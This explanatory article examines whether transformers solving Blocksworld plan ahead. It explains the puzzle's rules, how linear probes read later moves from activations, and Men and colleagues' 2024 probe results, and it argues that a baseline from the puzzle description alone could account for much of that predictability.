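# Probing for goal and lookahead representations in transformers solving Blocksworld

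## What is Blocksworld, and what does it mean to probe a transformer for a plan?

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which an agent moves blocks on a table, one at a time, to reach a required arrangement. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, can learn to solve small versions of it by writing out the moves as text. Some researchers want to know whether such a model has already computed its later moves when it writes the first one. To test this, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a later move or an intermediate goal from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing its output.

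When a probe successfully predicts later moves from a transformer's activations, there are two possible explanations. The model may compute those moves in advance and use them to choose its current move. Or its activations may represent only the current arrangement of blocks and the goal, which give the probe enough information to predict the later moves. The central problem of this research is telling these explanations apart.

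### The rules

Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that the puzzle has "little direct practical significance", but it is clear and simple, and planning researchers have used it as an example more than any other since the 1960s. A robotic gripper moves the blocks. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) lists the classical constraints: the gripper handles one block at a time, it can grasp a block only if nothing rests on top, and each block can have at most one other block directly on it. In the basic version, the table has room for every block.

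Planning programs describe an arrangement with predicates, which are statements about particular blocks that are either true or false. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (Asai, 2018) reproduces the standard list of five. on(x, y) means that block x sits directly on block y, ontable(x) means that x is on the table, clear(x) means that nothing is on x, holding(x) means that the gripper is holding x, and handempty means that the gripper is empty. Asai points out that clear(x) is strictly redundant, since one could write "no block is on x" instead, but it will matter later because "blue must be clear" is the typical intermediate goal of a Blocksworld plan.

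Four actions change the arrangement:

| Action | Must hold beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

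The general definitions, as Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, give them, are short. A state s is the set of statements true at a given moment. An action a has preconditions pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a), which are the three right-hand columns of the table. The agent may take the action if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is then

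s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of permitted actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every statement in the goal. An optimal plan is a plan with the fewest possible actions.

Carrying a block from one place to another takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. Here, "move" means the whole transfer, so a plan of three moves has six actions. Because every move takes two actions, a plan with the fewest moves also has the fewest actions.

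Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways if the hand is empty and we ignore where each stack stands on the table. *Compute the number of states for an n-block Blocks World planning problem* (BartMassey, 2024) offers a short program that counts the arrangements by stack size. Four blocks make 24 single towers, 24 arrangements with a stack of three and a lone block, 12 with two stacks of two, 12 with one stack of two and two lone blocks, and one with every block on the table. The same method gives 501 arrangements for five blocks and 4,051 for six.

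### Easy to solve, hard to solve well

Finding a plan is easy, because an agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, note that this takes at most 2m moves for m blocks. If the agent doesn't move any block that is already in its final position, with everything beneath it also correct, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because each misplaced block has to move at least once and this method moves it at most twice.

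Gupta and Nau proved that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast on every instance would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. They attribute the difficulty to deadlocks, in which blocks obstruct one another's final positions (or a block obstructs its own) and at least one of them has to be put on the table temporarily. One such detour can clear several deadlocks, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of detours that clears them all. The problem is NP-hard even when the goal specifies the position of every block. The length of an optimal plan is m − q + r, where m is the total number of blocks, q is the number already in their final positions, and r is the smallest number of detours needed.

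NP-hardness describes how the work grows as blocks are added, so we can't infer from it whether a model that solves six-block puzzles must be searching through possibilities. A conventional program can examine all 4,051 arrangements of six blocks almost instantly, and Slaney and Thiébaux's optimal planner handles up to about 150 blocks.

### One instance, worked through

In one Blocksworld problem with four blocks, red starts on blue and green starts on yellow, with blue and yellow on the table. The goal is a tower with red on green on blue, and yellow alone on the table.

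The optimal plan has three moves. It moves red to the table, green onto blue, and then red onto green. No shorter plan works. Green must end up on blue, so red must first come off blue. Red must end up on green, but it can't go there for good until green is on blue, because green can't move with red on top of it. Red therefore moves at least twice and green at least once. Gupta and Nau's formula also gives three: four blocks, minus the two already in place (blue and yellow), plus one detour. In their terms, red is "in its own way" because it is above blue both at the start and in the goal, yet has to move.

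The plan is also the only optimal one. A three-move plan has to move red, then green, then red again, so the only choice is where to put red first. It could go on the table or on green, but putting it on green would stop green from moving next.

Suppose the agent moves green to the table first. Green will have to move again, because the table is not its final place. The first move may look like progress, since it leaves yellow standing alone, as the goal requires. But red still needs its two moves, so the total is four moves, or eight actions, when six actions would be enough.

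*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents such puzzles to language models as text with blanks. The prompt gives the rules, initial state and goal state, followed by the plan as a series of incomplete steps. The format uses only two verbs, "pick-up" and "stack", and treats the table as another place to stack a block. In that format, the instance reads as follows.

| Step | Text before the blank | Answer | Arrangement afterwards |
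|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick-up | red | red in hand; blue clear; green on yellow |
| 2 | stack red on-top-of | table | red and blue alone; green on yellow |
| 3 | pick-up | green | green in hand; red, blue and yellow alone |
| 4 | stack green on-top-of | blue | green on blue; red and yellow alone |
| 5 | pick-up | red | red in hand; green on blue; yellow alone |
| 6 | stack red on-top-of | green | red on green on blue; yellow alone |

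The six answers are red, table, green, blue, red, green. Asking whether the model "has a plan" means asking whether its activations already contain information about the "green" of step 3 or the "blue" of step 4 when it is about to write the first "red".

### Greedy choice and lookahead

Men and colleagues describe a greedy model as one that, after step t, considers only the action at step t + 1. A model with lookahead also considers later actions and uses them to choose the action at t + 1.

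A greedy planner, which ranks each possible first move by how many of the goal's conditions hold afterwards, would choose the wrong move in this instance. Moving red onto green scores well because the goal has red on green, and moving green to the table scores well because it leaves yellow alone. Moving red to the table is the only correct first move, but it satisfies no new condition, so the planner would rank it below the other two, which each lead to a plan of four moves. This problem has long been well known in planning research. Sussman's anomaly, a three-block puzzle from the 1970s, became famous because an agent that achieves one part of the goal too early has to undo it to achieve the rest.

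A system with lookahead would move red to the table because of what that makes possible two and three moves later. With red on the table, blue is clear, so green can go straight to its final place, and red can then follow.

A less crude greedy rule can find the optimal plan for this instance. One such rule is "if a clear block is in its own way, put it on the table; otherwise move a block to its final place if you can". It moves red to the table, then green to blue, then red to green. At each step it compares the current state with the goal and computes nothing about later moves. A model that had learned a rule like this from its training examples would write the same six words as a model that looked ahead. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of lookahead, which is the main reason for examining the activations as well.

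### What a transformer computes

Only a few facts about transformers are needed. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position and layer. In the models that Fritzsche and colleagues trained, for instance, a hidden state has 768 numbers. Writing h for a hidden state, i for the position and ℓ for the layer, each layer performs the update

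h_i^ℓ = h_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ.

The term a is the output of attention, which carries information between positions. For each position, attention computes weights over positions in the text and adds in a weighted sum of what they hold. The term m is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. In models that write text from left to right, attention uses information only from the current position and earlier ones.

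At the final layer L, the model turns the hidden state of the last position, N, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p = softmax(E h_N^L).

The matrix E has one row per token, so the product gives each token a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The model uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. This process, called next-token prediction, produces all of the model's output.

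Probing is interesting because of the left-to-right restriction. When the text has reached "step 1: pick-up", the hidden states depend only on the rules, the initial state, the goal state and those last few words. The answers to steps 2 to 6 have not been written yet, so a probe that predicts the answer to step 4 from a hidden state at that point has not found it already written down as step 4. Men and colleagues supply the correct earlier answers as the text proceeds (teacher forcing), so by step 5 the hidden states can also depend on "red, table, green, blue".

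### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher runs the trained transformer on many puzzles and saves the hidden state at a chosen position and layer each time. Next to each saved vector goes a label, such as the colour of the block that the optimal plan lifts at step 3. The linear probe is then a single formula,

softmax(Wh),

in which h is the saved hidden state and W is a matrix with one row for each possible label. Each row produces a weighted sum of the numbers in h, softmax turns the sums into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the probe's prediction. Training adjusts W until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. The transformer itself stays as it was.

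Probes are tested on puzzles held out from training, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit a few hundred examples largely by memorising them. Men and colleagues took 400 puzzles that the model had solved correctly and used 320 for training and 80 for testing. They trained a separate probe for every layer and for every part of the prompt (the initial state, the goal state and the individual steps). They also trained nonlinear probes of the form softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This extra stage lets a probe calculate more for itself, so its success may reveal less about the model. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, prefer linear probes because their limited capacity makes success more informative about how the model has organised its hidden states.

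A probe's score is informative only when compared with what a probe could score without the information being tested for. Emami and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a proposed action was valid, meaning that its preconditions held. Invalid actions often made up more than 90% of their examples, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always answering "invalid". They therefore reported F1, on which such a probe scores zero. F1 combines the fraction of actions labelled valid that really were valid with the fraction of valid actions that the probe found.

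A property is "decodable" if a probe predicts it on unseen examples better than a stated baseline. Lookahead requires a stricter baseline, which is the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches from information that involves no lookahead, such as the initial state and the goal. Decodability doesn't mean that the model uses the property. To test that, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

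### Current state, goal and future action

Probing studies of Blocksworld test for different things, and calling them all a "plan" can easily obscure the difference. The worked instance illustrates this at the point where the red block has just been moved to the table and the model is about to fill in step 3.

The current state at that moment has red, blue and yellow on the table and green on yellow. The prompt doesn't describe this arrangement, so a model that represents it must have combined the initial state with the move made since. This is state tracking, which doesn't require representing later moves. Men and colleagues probe for the current state by asking what is directly above and directly below each of six blocks, where the possible answers are the six colours, the table and the "sky". Emami and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no probe for each statement about the blocks. Five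 blocks give 36 statements: 20 about which block is on which, five each for ontable, clear and holding, and one for whether the hand is empty.

The goal state, red on green on blue with yellow alone, is given in the prompt, so a probe that finds it in the hidden states may only be detecting a copy of the text. Finding a subgoal is more informative. Before the first move, for example, blue is not yet clear, and it must be cleared before green can be placed on it. The prompt doesn't include this subgoal, so either the model or the probe has to infer it.

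A future action is any action later than the one the model is about to write. At step 3, the model is about to write "green", and the future actions are the answers "blue", "red" and "green" of steps 4 to 6. The goal text already states what green and red must each sit on. Men and colleagues train their probes to output a colour for each of the six steps, but count only the steps still to come. Of the properties a probe may target, future actions bear most directly on lookahead. Probe results for them are also the easiest to misread, because the current state and the goal together narrow down the later moves so much.

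### Why researchers chose this puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of how language models handle puzzles of increasing difficulty, recommends Blocksworld as a test because it requires "forward thinking, and state tracking". The study focuses mainly on whether models succeed.

 For probing, that mixture is both the attraction and the trouble, since these are the two abilities that a probe has to tell apart.

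Blocksworld has practical advantages for probing. The initial state and the goal state together specify where every block is and where it must go, so the model can plan without exploring first. The labels are also exact. A conventional planner can compute the optimal plan, and Men and colleagues kept only test puzzles with a single optimal plan, so every blank has one right answer. They contrast this with everyday planning, such as working out how to make a meal, where no standard answer exists to train a probe on.

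Researchers can also set the length of the plan. Men and colleagues built puzzles with four, five or six blocks and optimal plans of two, four and six steps, which lets them test how many steps ahead a probe can predict accurately. *The Illusion of Thinking* lists other settings that can be varied, including the number of stacks and the complexity of the initial and goal arrangements. Limiting the number of stacks changes the puzzle somewhat, because there may not be room to put a block on the table, but Gupta and Nau showed that finding some plan is still easy and finding an optimal one is still NP-hard.

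Emami and colleagues object that the fill-in-the-blank format simplifies the planning task significantly, and the worked instance supports this objection. The format already specifies whether each step lifts or stacks a block and when the plan ends. At step 1 only red and green are clear, so a model that chose randomly between them would pick the right block half the time.

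## Can a language model's later moves be read from its activations before it writes them?

A language model's later moves can be read from its activations to a considerable extent, according to the only set of experiments that has tried this on Blocksworld. Men and colleagues released the experiments in June 2024 and believed they were the first to investigate how large language models plan internally. At the first step of a six-step plan, their probe predicted the third move with an accuracy of 0.95 and the last move with an accuracy of 0.51. Both models they used date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters, so the results don't measure what current systems do.

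Training on whole plans can put information about step 6 into the hidden states at step 1. When the model predicts the answer at step 6, attention uses the hidden states at all earlier positions, so an update that makes that answer more likely can also change what the model computes at those positions. This effect isn't obvious, and *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* notes that training on next-token prediction has encouraged the view that a model works out one token at a time without regard to what follows.

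### The models and their puzzles

The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, from Meta, and Vicuna-7B, a Llama model that other researchers trained further on conversations. Because the two are closely related, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independently built models would be.

Men and colleagues thought that open models of this kind had only preliminary planning abilities, so they first trained both on Blocksworld. They adjusted all the weights (full fine-tuning) in three passes over 567 solved puzzles, in batches of 20, for a total of about 85 updates. They therefore probed models that had just learned to write optimal plans in one fixed format, and the hidden states may not resemble those of an ordinary chat model given the same puzzle.

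The puzzles had at most four piles. Each blank counts as one step, so a six-step plan has three moves. Of the 567 training puzzles, 472 were of the hardest kind, which needed six steps. The test set had 1,579 puzzles, of which 709 had six blocks and needed six steps.

One example puzzle starts with white on gray on red on blue, with black and green each alone and the fourth pile empty. The goal has gray on black, red on blue, and green and white alone. The answers are white, table, gray, black. The brief rules in the prompt cover picking up a block and stacking it on another, but omit that a block with something on top of it has to stay where it is. The models had to learn that from the training plans.

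When a puzzle had several optimal plans, Men and colleagues put one of them in the training set. They limited the test set to puzzles with a single optimal plan. If two successive moves could be swapped and the plan still worked, the puzzle would have two optimal plans, so the moves in a test puzzle depend on one another in a chain. One move typically uncovers the block that moves next or prepares the place it will go. In the printed example, the gray block can't move until the white one has been moved.

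On the hardest level, with six blocks and six steps, Llama completed 61% of the plans and Vicuna 63%, where a completed plan has all six answers right. If the six blanks were equally hard and the errors independent, 61% would correspond to about 92% per blank. Men and colleagues supplied the correct earlier answers at every blank. This does not affect the completion rates, because when a model gets every answer right, its own earlier answers are the same text as the supplied ones.

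The 400 solved puzzles used for the probes all came from this hardest level. If they belonged to the test set, they were nearly all of the 430 to 450 that each model got right. On a solved puzzle, the optimal plan and the text that the model will write are the same six words, so a probe that computed the solution from the puzzle's description in the hidden state would get the same score as a probe that detected what the model was going to write. Their scores would differ on puzzles that the model got wrong, but Men and colleagues didn't probe those.

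### Where they probed, and for what

Men and colleagues probed the initial state, the goal state, and two parts of each plan step. These parts are the "action", apparently the words "pick-up" or "stack … on-top-of", and the "color", the answer that fills the blank. A stretch of text contains several tokens, each with its own hidden state, and they don't explain whether they averaged the hidden states or picked one.

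The order of the text limits what the hidden states at each position can encode. Hidden states in the description of the initial state can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes later. Hidden states in the goal description can depend on both the initial state and the goal, and a model could work out its whole plan there before writing any of it. At the "color" position of step 1, the text already contains the first answer.

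This last point affects what "at step 1" means. Men and colleagues describe the future-move probe as testing what the activations contain after the model has carried out the first step. If some of their step 1 scores come from the "color" position, then for those scores the second answer is the next blank, only a few fixed words away. Predicting it successfully would show that the model was preparing its next answer, which even a greedy model has to do at some point. Scores for answers two or more steps away don't have this problem.

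For the current state, the probe predicts what is above and below each of the six blocks. These 12 questions have eight possible answers each, so the output is a 12 by 8 matrix of probabilities. In the printed example, the correct answers at the start are gray above and blue below for red, and sky above and gray below for white. For the plan, Men and colleagues describe the output as six colours, although "table" can also be an answer at the even-numbered steps.

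A hidden state in a model of this size has 4,096 numbers, so even a linear probe has 4,096 weights for each possible answer, and it was trained on only 320 puzzles. With so few examples, a probe may memorise the training puzzles or fail to find information that is present. A larger training set might have produced higher scores.

### The current state becomes harder to predict

Men and colleagues scored the state probes with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, weighted by how common that answer is. They plot one curve for each stretch of text. The scores rise from the lower layers to the higher ones and are lower at step 6 than at step 2. The linear and nonlinear probes show the same trends.

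The two kinds of probe agree, and the paper concludes from this that the models store the current state linearly, so that a weighted sum is enough to recover it. That seems reasonable, but a probe could score fairly well by learning that "sky" and "table" are common answers, even if it picked up little about which colour sits on which. Every pile has one block with sky above it and one with the table below it, so in a six-block arrangement with three piles, half of the 12 answers are "sky" or "table", and with four piles two thirds are. Weighted F1 reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

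The paper attributes the fall in probe accuracy between step 2 and step 6 to the models' difficulty keeping track of the blocks as the plan proceeds. This fits a model that updates its record after each move and accumulates errors. Another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the model stops representing the whole arrangement because it no longer needs it. To fill the sixth blank, it only has to find where the block in its gripper belongs. After the last answer of a solved puzzle, the current state is the goal state, which the prompt describes in full. If the label at step 6 is the arrangement after that answer, the probe does worse than at step 2 even though the information is in the text.

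A falling state score is therefore poor evidence about how well the models could track the blocks if they had to. It is somewhat relevant to lookahead, because a model that computes later moves step by step must keep some record of the arrangement those moves would produce.

### Later answers, step by step

Men and colleagues report the full future-move results as a grid with one score for each pair of current step and later step. The table shows the linear probe's accuracy, with Llama's score first and Vicuna's second.

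| Answer predicted | At step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | At step 4 | At step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (destination) | 0.85 / 0.85 | | | | |
| Step 3 (block to lift) | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.77 | | | |
| Step 4 (destination) | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.75 | | |
| Step 5 (block to lift) | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.77 | |
| Step 6 (destination) | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.85 |

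Men and colleagues stress Llama's score of 0.51 for the sixth answer at step 1, which is about 41 of the 80 test puzzles. Guessing at random among six colours and the table would give about 0.14. That is a very weak baseline, because the prompt itself contains a good deal of information about later moves, and Men and colleagues report no accuracy for a probe that sees only the puzzle. The sixth answer is therefore predictable from the hidden states, but nobody has shown that it is decodable in the sense that a probe on those states beats a relevant baseline.

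They identify two trends in the grid. In the first column, accuracy tends to fall for more distant answers, from 0.85 for the second to 0.51 for the sixth. They claim that accuracy rises from left to right along a row as the answer comes closer. Their example is the sixth answer, where Llama's score goes from 0.51 at step 1 to 0.80 at step 5.

The first trend holds only loosely, since the third answer is easier to predict than the second in both models, and the fifth is slightly easier than the fourth. The second trend holds for the endpoints in that example but not for the rows in general. For the third answer, accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.81 in Llama and from 0.94 to 0.77 in Vicuna as the model gets one step closer. Vicuna's score for the sixth answer drops from 0.57 to 0.38 between steps 1 and 2 before it recovers. With 80 test puzzles, a difference of a few points means little, but several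 of these are much larger.

The irregularities also follow a pattern, which Men and colleagues don't mention. Scores tend to be higher at lifting steps (1, 3 and 5) than at the stacking steps just after them. This is clearest when the probe predicts which block the model will lift next. At step 1 the probe predicts the block for step 3 almost perfectly, and at step 3 it predicts the block for step 5 with an accuracy of 0.89 in both models. At steps 2 and 4, when the same lifts are only one step away, accuracy drops to between 0.71 and 0.81.

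A plan that firmed up steadily wouldn't obviously produce this pattern of scores. The model may instead compare candidates whenever it has to choose a block to lift, with the block it will lift after that often among them. In the printed example, gray is directly under white, so a model that considers the top of that pile at step 1 may well represent gray too. At a stacking step, the model needs a destination, so the other candidates would matter less. This explanation is a guess based on the scores, which could also come from a model that looks two steps ahead at each lifting step, with the information fading in between.

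The nonlinear probe scores almost the same as the linear probe, within 0.05 everywhere for Llama and within 0.03 for Vicuna. On the sixth answer at step 1, it scores 0.50 for Llama and 0.58 for Vicuna. Either a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract the information that allows the prediction, or 320 puzzles are too few for the nonlinear probe's extra stage to learn anything useful.

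### The best score in each cell

Each number in the grid is the highest accuracy among the many probes that Men and colleagues trained for that pair of steps. They don't specify which probes they compared. The comparison must include probes from different layers, of which each model has 32, and it may also include probes from both the "action" and "color" positions within a step.

Taking the maximum accuracy across layers tests whether the information is anywhere in the network, but it inflates the score when the same 80 puzzles are used to choose the best probe and to measure it. Among many probes with similar true accuracy, the one that scores highest does so partly because it happens to suit those puzzles. Neighbouring layers hold similar hidden states, so the inflation is smaller than it would be with 32 unrelated probes. The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of puzzles and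 report its accuracy on another, but the paper's 4:1 split leaves no third set for this.

The maxima also make it risky to read a row from left to right as a progression. The 0.51 at step 1 and the 0.80 at step 5 may come from different layers and different kinds of position, so the increase doesn't show that a single representation of the sixth answer becomes clearer.

### Early layers or late ones?

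Men and colleagues give two accounts of which layers hold information about future decisions. They write in the abstract and in the introduction to the probing experiments that the "middle and upper layers" encode a few short-term future decisions. But they write in the list of contributions, the discussion of the results and the conclusion that these decisions are "enriched in the early layers".

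The two accounts may be compatible. When discussing the current state, the paper treats the rise in accuracy from layer to layer as evidence that the early layers are "enriching" the representation. Information about later moves could likewise build up in the early layers and then remain in the middle and upper ones. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, though, and the grid doesn't show which layer produced each maximum.

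In a separate analysis, Men and colleagues found that the models' answer for the current blank becomes stable between roughly the 15th and 20th layers. Information about a later move can influence that answer only if it is present by then. If it appeared only in higher layers, it would come too late to affect the current choice, although the model could still use it at later steps. Comparing the probe's score at each layer, taken at the position just before the blank, with the layer at which the answer settles would show whether the information appears early enough for lookahead.

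### What Men and colleagues concluded

Men and colleagues tested their Look-Ahead Planning Decisions Existence Hypothesis, which holds that when planning succeeds and the puzzle is fully described, a probe can detect decisions for steps in the near future "to some extent" in the model's internal representations. They consider this demonstrated. They also conclude from the falling accuracy for distant steps that the models have difficulty planning far ahead, and they call the models' lookahead ability "still relatively preliminary". For causal support, they offer an experiment that hides earlier answers from the model.

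The grid supports the hypothesis as a modest claim about what a probe can detect, but it is harder to draw conclusions from this about the model's own behaviour. They infer from the 0.51 that the model "stores information about future decisions in advance", and they count the decline down the first column as further support. But the decline doesn't favour this explanation over another, in which the model stores no decisions and the probe infers each answer from the puzzle. We would also expect a decline in that case, provided that later answers are harder to infer.

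*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) raises this objection to work on planning in language models more generally. It argues that decoding a later token isn't enough to show planning, if planning means reasoning about the steps needed to reach that token. It proposes a causal definition, under which the model must have a representation of the later token that causes it to write that token. For backward planning, the representation must also cause the model to write the earlier words that make the later token appropriate. In the worked Blocksworld example, a representation of "green goes onto blue" would have to be part of the reason the model first moves red to the table, which a probe score can't establish, however high it is.

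Men and colleagues state two limits of their study. Their methods require access to a model's internals, which excluded the strongest systems of the time, such as ChatGPT, and they studied only Blocksworld. Neither limit concerns the possibility that the probe computes the later moves itself instead of reading them from the activations.

Men and colleagues presented the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024. The published abstract makes a stronger claim than the June preprint, which said that the layers encode future decisions "to some extent when planning is successful". The published version omits that qualification. It also says the study investigated whether the model has "considered" future decisions in advance, while the preprint used "encoded", which is much closer to what a probe measures. The published abstract gives no accuracies and mentions no baseline,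 and all the scores quoted above come from the preprint. *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the short version of the finding, that the middle and upper layers encode a few short-term future decisions.

### Has anyone repeated it?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the future-move probes or any other study that probes for later moves on Blocksworld. This is a little surprising, since the experiment needs only two freely available models and a few hundred synthetic puzzles.

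The closest later study, by Emami and colleagues, probes for valid actions and for statements about the blocks, but these concern the current arrangement rather than future moves. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses how models represent actions during long written reasoning in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the puzzle that replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words. It finds that the types of action separate clearly at around layers 20 to 30. This doesn't show that the models represent their later moves, because a model could represent what "stack" means very well without having decided what to stack three steps later.

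Researchers have probed for future steps in other tasks. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict the later course of a model's written reasoning from its hidden states, and found limited foresight. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is the closest in design, and studies a language model navigating grids of size 7 to 15. Its probe is a small transformer of one, two or four layers that predicts the whole route at once from a fixed set of activations. The probe can't use its prediction for one step in making the next, so it can't simply work out the route move by move. A four-layer probe can still do more computation of its own than a linear probe can.

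That study also scores its probe more strictly. It reports how often the probe predicts all of the first N actions of the route correctly, for N from 1 to 10. Men and colleagues score each answer separately, so their results don't show how often a probe could recover a complete plan. At step 1, Llama's scores for the five remaining answers are 0.85, 0.95, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.51, so the best probes could get all five right on at most 51% of the puzzles, or about 21% if their errors were independent.

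## How much of a later move can be read off the puzzle without lookahead?

In principle, a later move can be read off the puzzle completely. Every test puzzle that Men and colleagues used has exactly one optimal plan, so the rules, the initial state and the goal state together determine all six answers. Any activations that preserve the prompt therefore contain the later moves too, whether or not the model has worked them out. Nobody has measured how much of this information a simple probe could extract, but some of the amount can be worked out by hand, and it is substantial.

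### The argument from determinism

Write x for the prompt and a_k for the answer at step k. When the optimal plan is unique, a_k = f_k(x), where f_k is the function that a conventional planner computes. Let h(x) be a hidden state at some position after the description of the puzzle. If no two puzzles produce the same hidden state, then h(x) determines x, and so

a_k = f_k(x) = g_k(h(x))

for some function g_k. A probe flexible enough to represent g_k would predict every later move perfectly. It would do so for a greedy model, for a model that fails the puzzle and, in general, even for a transformer with random weights, because nothing in the argument depends on what the model does with the puzzle.

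The condition on hidden states is easy to meet. Six blocks have 4,051 arrangements, so there are about 16.4 million pairs of initial and goal states. Distinguishing all of these pairs takes 24 bits, and a hidden state in these models has 4,096 numbers.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a general version of this for probes that look for grammar in BERT, an earlier language model. They measured what a representation R reveals about a property T by the mutual information

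I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Processing data can't add information about T, a result known as the data-processing inequality, so BERT's output can't contain more about the grammar of a sentence than the sentence does. It can't contain less either, as long as different sentences produce different outputs. For Blocksworld puzzles with a unique plan, H(a_k | x) is zero, so the activations contain everything there is to know about each later move. A perfect probe would teach us about Blocksworld and nothing about the model.

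The experiment is still useful because real probes are far from perfect. A linear probe trained on 320 puzzles finds only what a weighted sum can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but they offer no measure of ease. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures it as the amount of information a learner with limited data could extract. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this quantity, so a transformer can make later moves more available to a probe than they were in the prompt. A probe score can therefore be informative, provided that we compare it with a baseline from the initial state and the goal state.

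That comparison can make a result much less impressive. In one test by Pimentel and colleagues, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. But a vector for the word alone, without its sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, about 4% of the original uncertainty, and it had any advantage in only five of eleven languages. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure only what a representation adds to such a baseline.

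The determinism argument applies again after each move. If a puzzle has only one optimal plan, the remaining moves are the only optimal plan from the current state, because another equally short way to finish would give the whole puzzle a second optimal plan. The current state and the goal therefore determine every later move, so a model that tracks the current state perfectly has every later move implicit in its activations, even if it never computes one.

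### The end of the plan can be the easiest part

In the worked instance, red starts on blue and green on yellow. The prompt lists each pile from the top, so the goal tower appears as "red on green on blue". The answers are red, table, green, blue, red, green. The last two are the top two blocks of the goal tower, and they come last because an agent has to build a tower from the bottom up. The third and fourth, green and blue, are the next pair down. A probe that copied colours from the goal text in the right order would get four of the six answers right, including the two most distant, without any search.

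The first answer is harder to find because the goal text alone doesn't favour red over green. The choice depends on the subgoal of clearing blue, which the prompt doesn't state. The second answer, "table", requires the further inference that red can't go on green yet, even though the goal puts it there.

Distant moves can therefore be easier to predict than near ones. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in small language models trained to find a path between two fixed nodes of a graph. The prompt described the graph as a list of connected pairs in random order. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the model's activations before it wrote anything shared more information with its final-layer state when it chose the second node than with its final-layer state when it chose the first.

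Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that there is less uncertainty near the goal, and that the model may work backwards from it, as a person might. But the node just before the goal must be paired with it in the list, so a simple lookup narrows the options considerably. In their other synthetic task, an artificial grammar in which nearby tokens matter most, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead.

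In Blocksworld too, a probe's accuracy may depend less on how far ahead the answer is than on how many facts from the prompt the probe has to combine.

### Comparing the start with the goal

The example that Men and colleagues print is easier than the worked instance because only two blocks sit on something different in the goal. White moves from gray to the table, and gray moves from red to black. Those two changes contain all four answers (white, table, gray, black), and white has to move first because it is on top of gray.

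No block makes a detour in this puzzle. Gupta and Nau proved that when a puzzle has no deadlocks, hill-climbing, which improves the arrangement one step at a time, always finds an optimal plan. Test puzzles without detours are even simpler. At each step, exactly one block can go straight to its final place, because if two could, either could go first and the puzzle would have two optimal plans instead of one. (The limit of four piles may create rare exceptions.) A model could solve all such puzzles by finding that block at each step, with no lookahead.

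Suppose we guess the last answer of a six-step plan with a crude rule, by picking a misplaced block at random and naming what the goal puts beneath it. A block is misplaced if it, or any block beneath it, is not where the goal requires. A six-step plan has three moves, so the puzzle starts with either three misplaced blocks that each move once, or two misplaced blocks, one of which moves twice (a detour). In both cases, the last move takes a misplaced block to its final place. The rule is therefore right at least a third of the time, and at least half the time in puzzles with a detour.

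After each move, the same rule can be applied to the current state instead of the initial state. The table compares its success rate with the linear-probe scores for the sixth answer. The rule's success rates come from counting misplaced blocks and are not in the paper.

| Point in the plan | Random pick among misplaced blocks | Llama's probe | Vicuna's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move under way (steps 1 and 2) | at least 0.33, or 0.50 with a detour | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.57, 0.38 |
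| Second move under way (steps 3 and 4) | at least 0.50 | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.63 |
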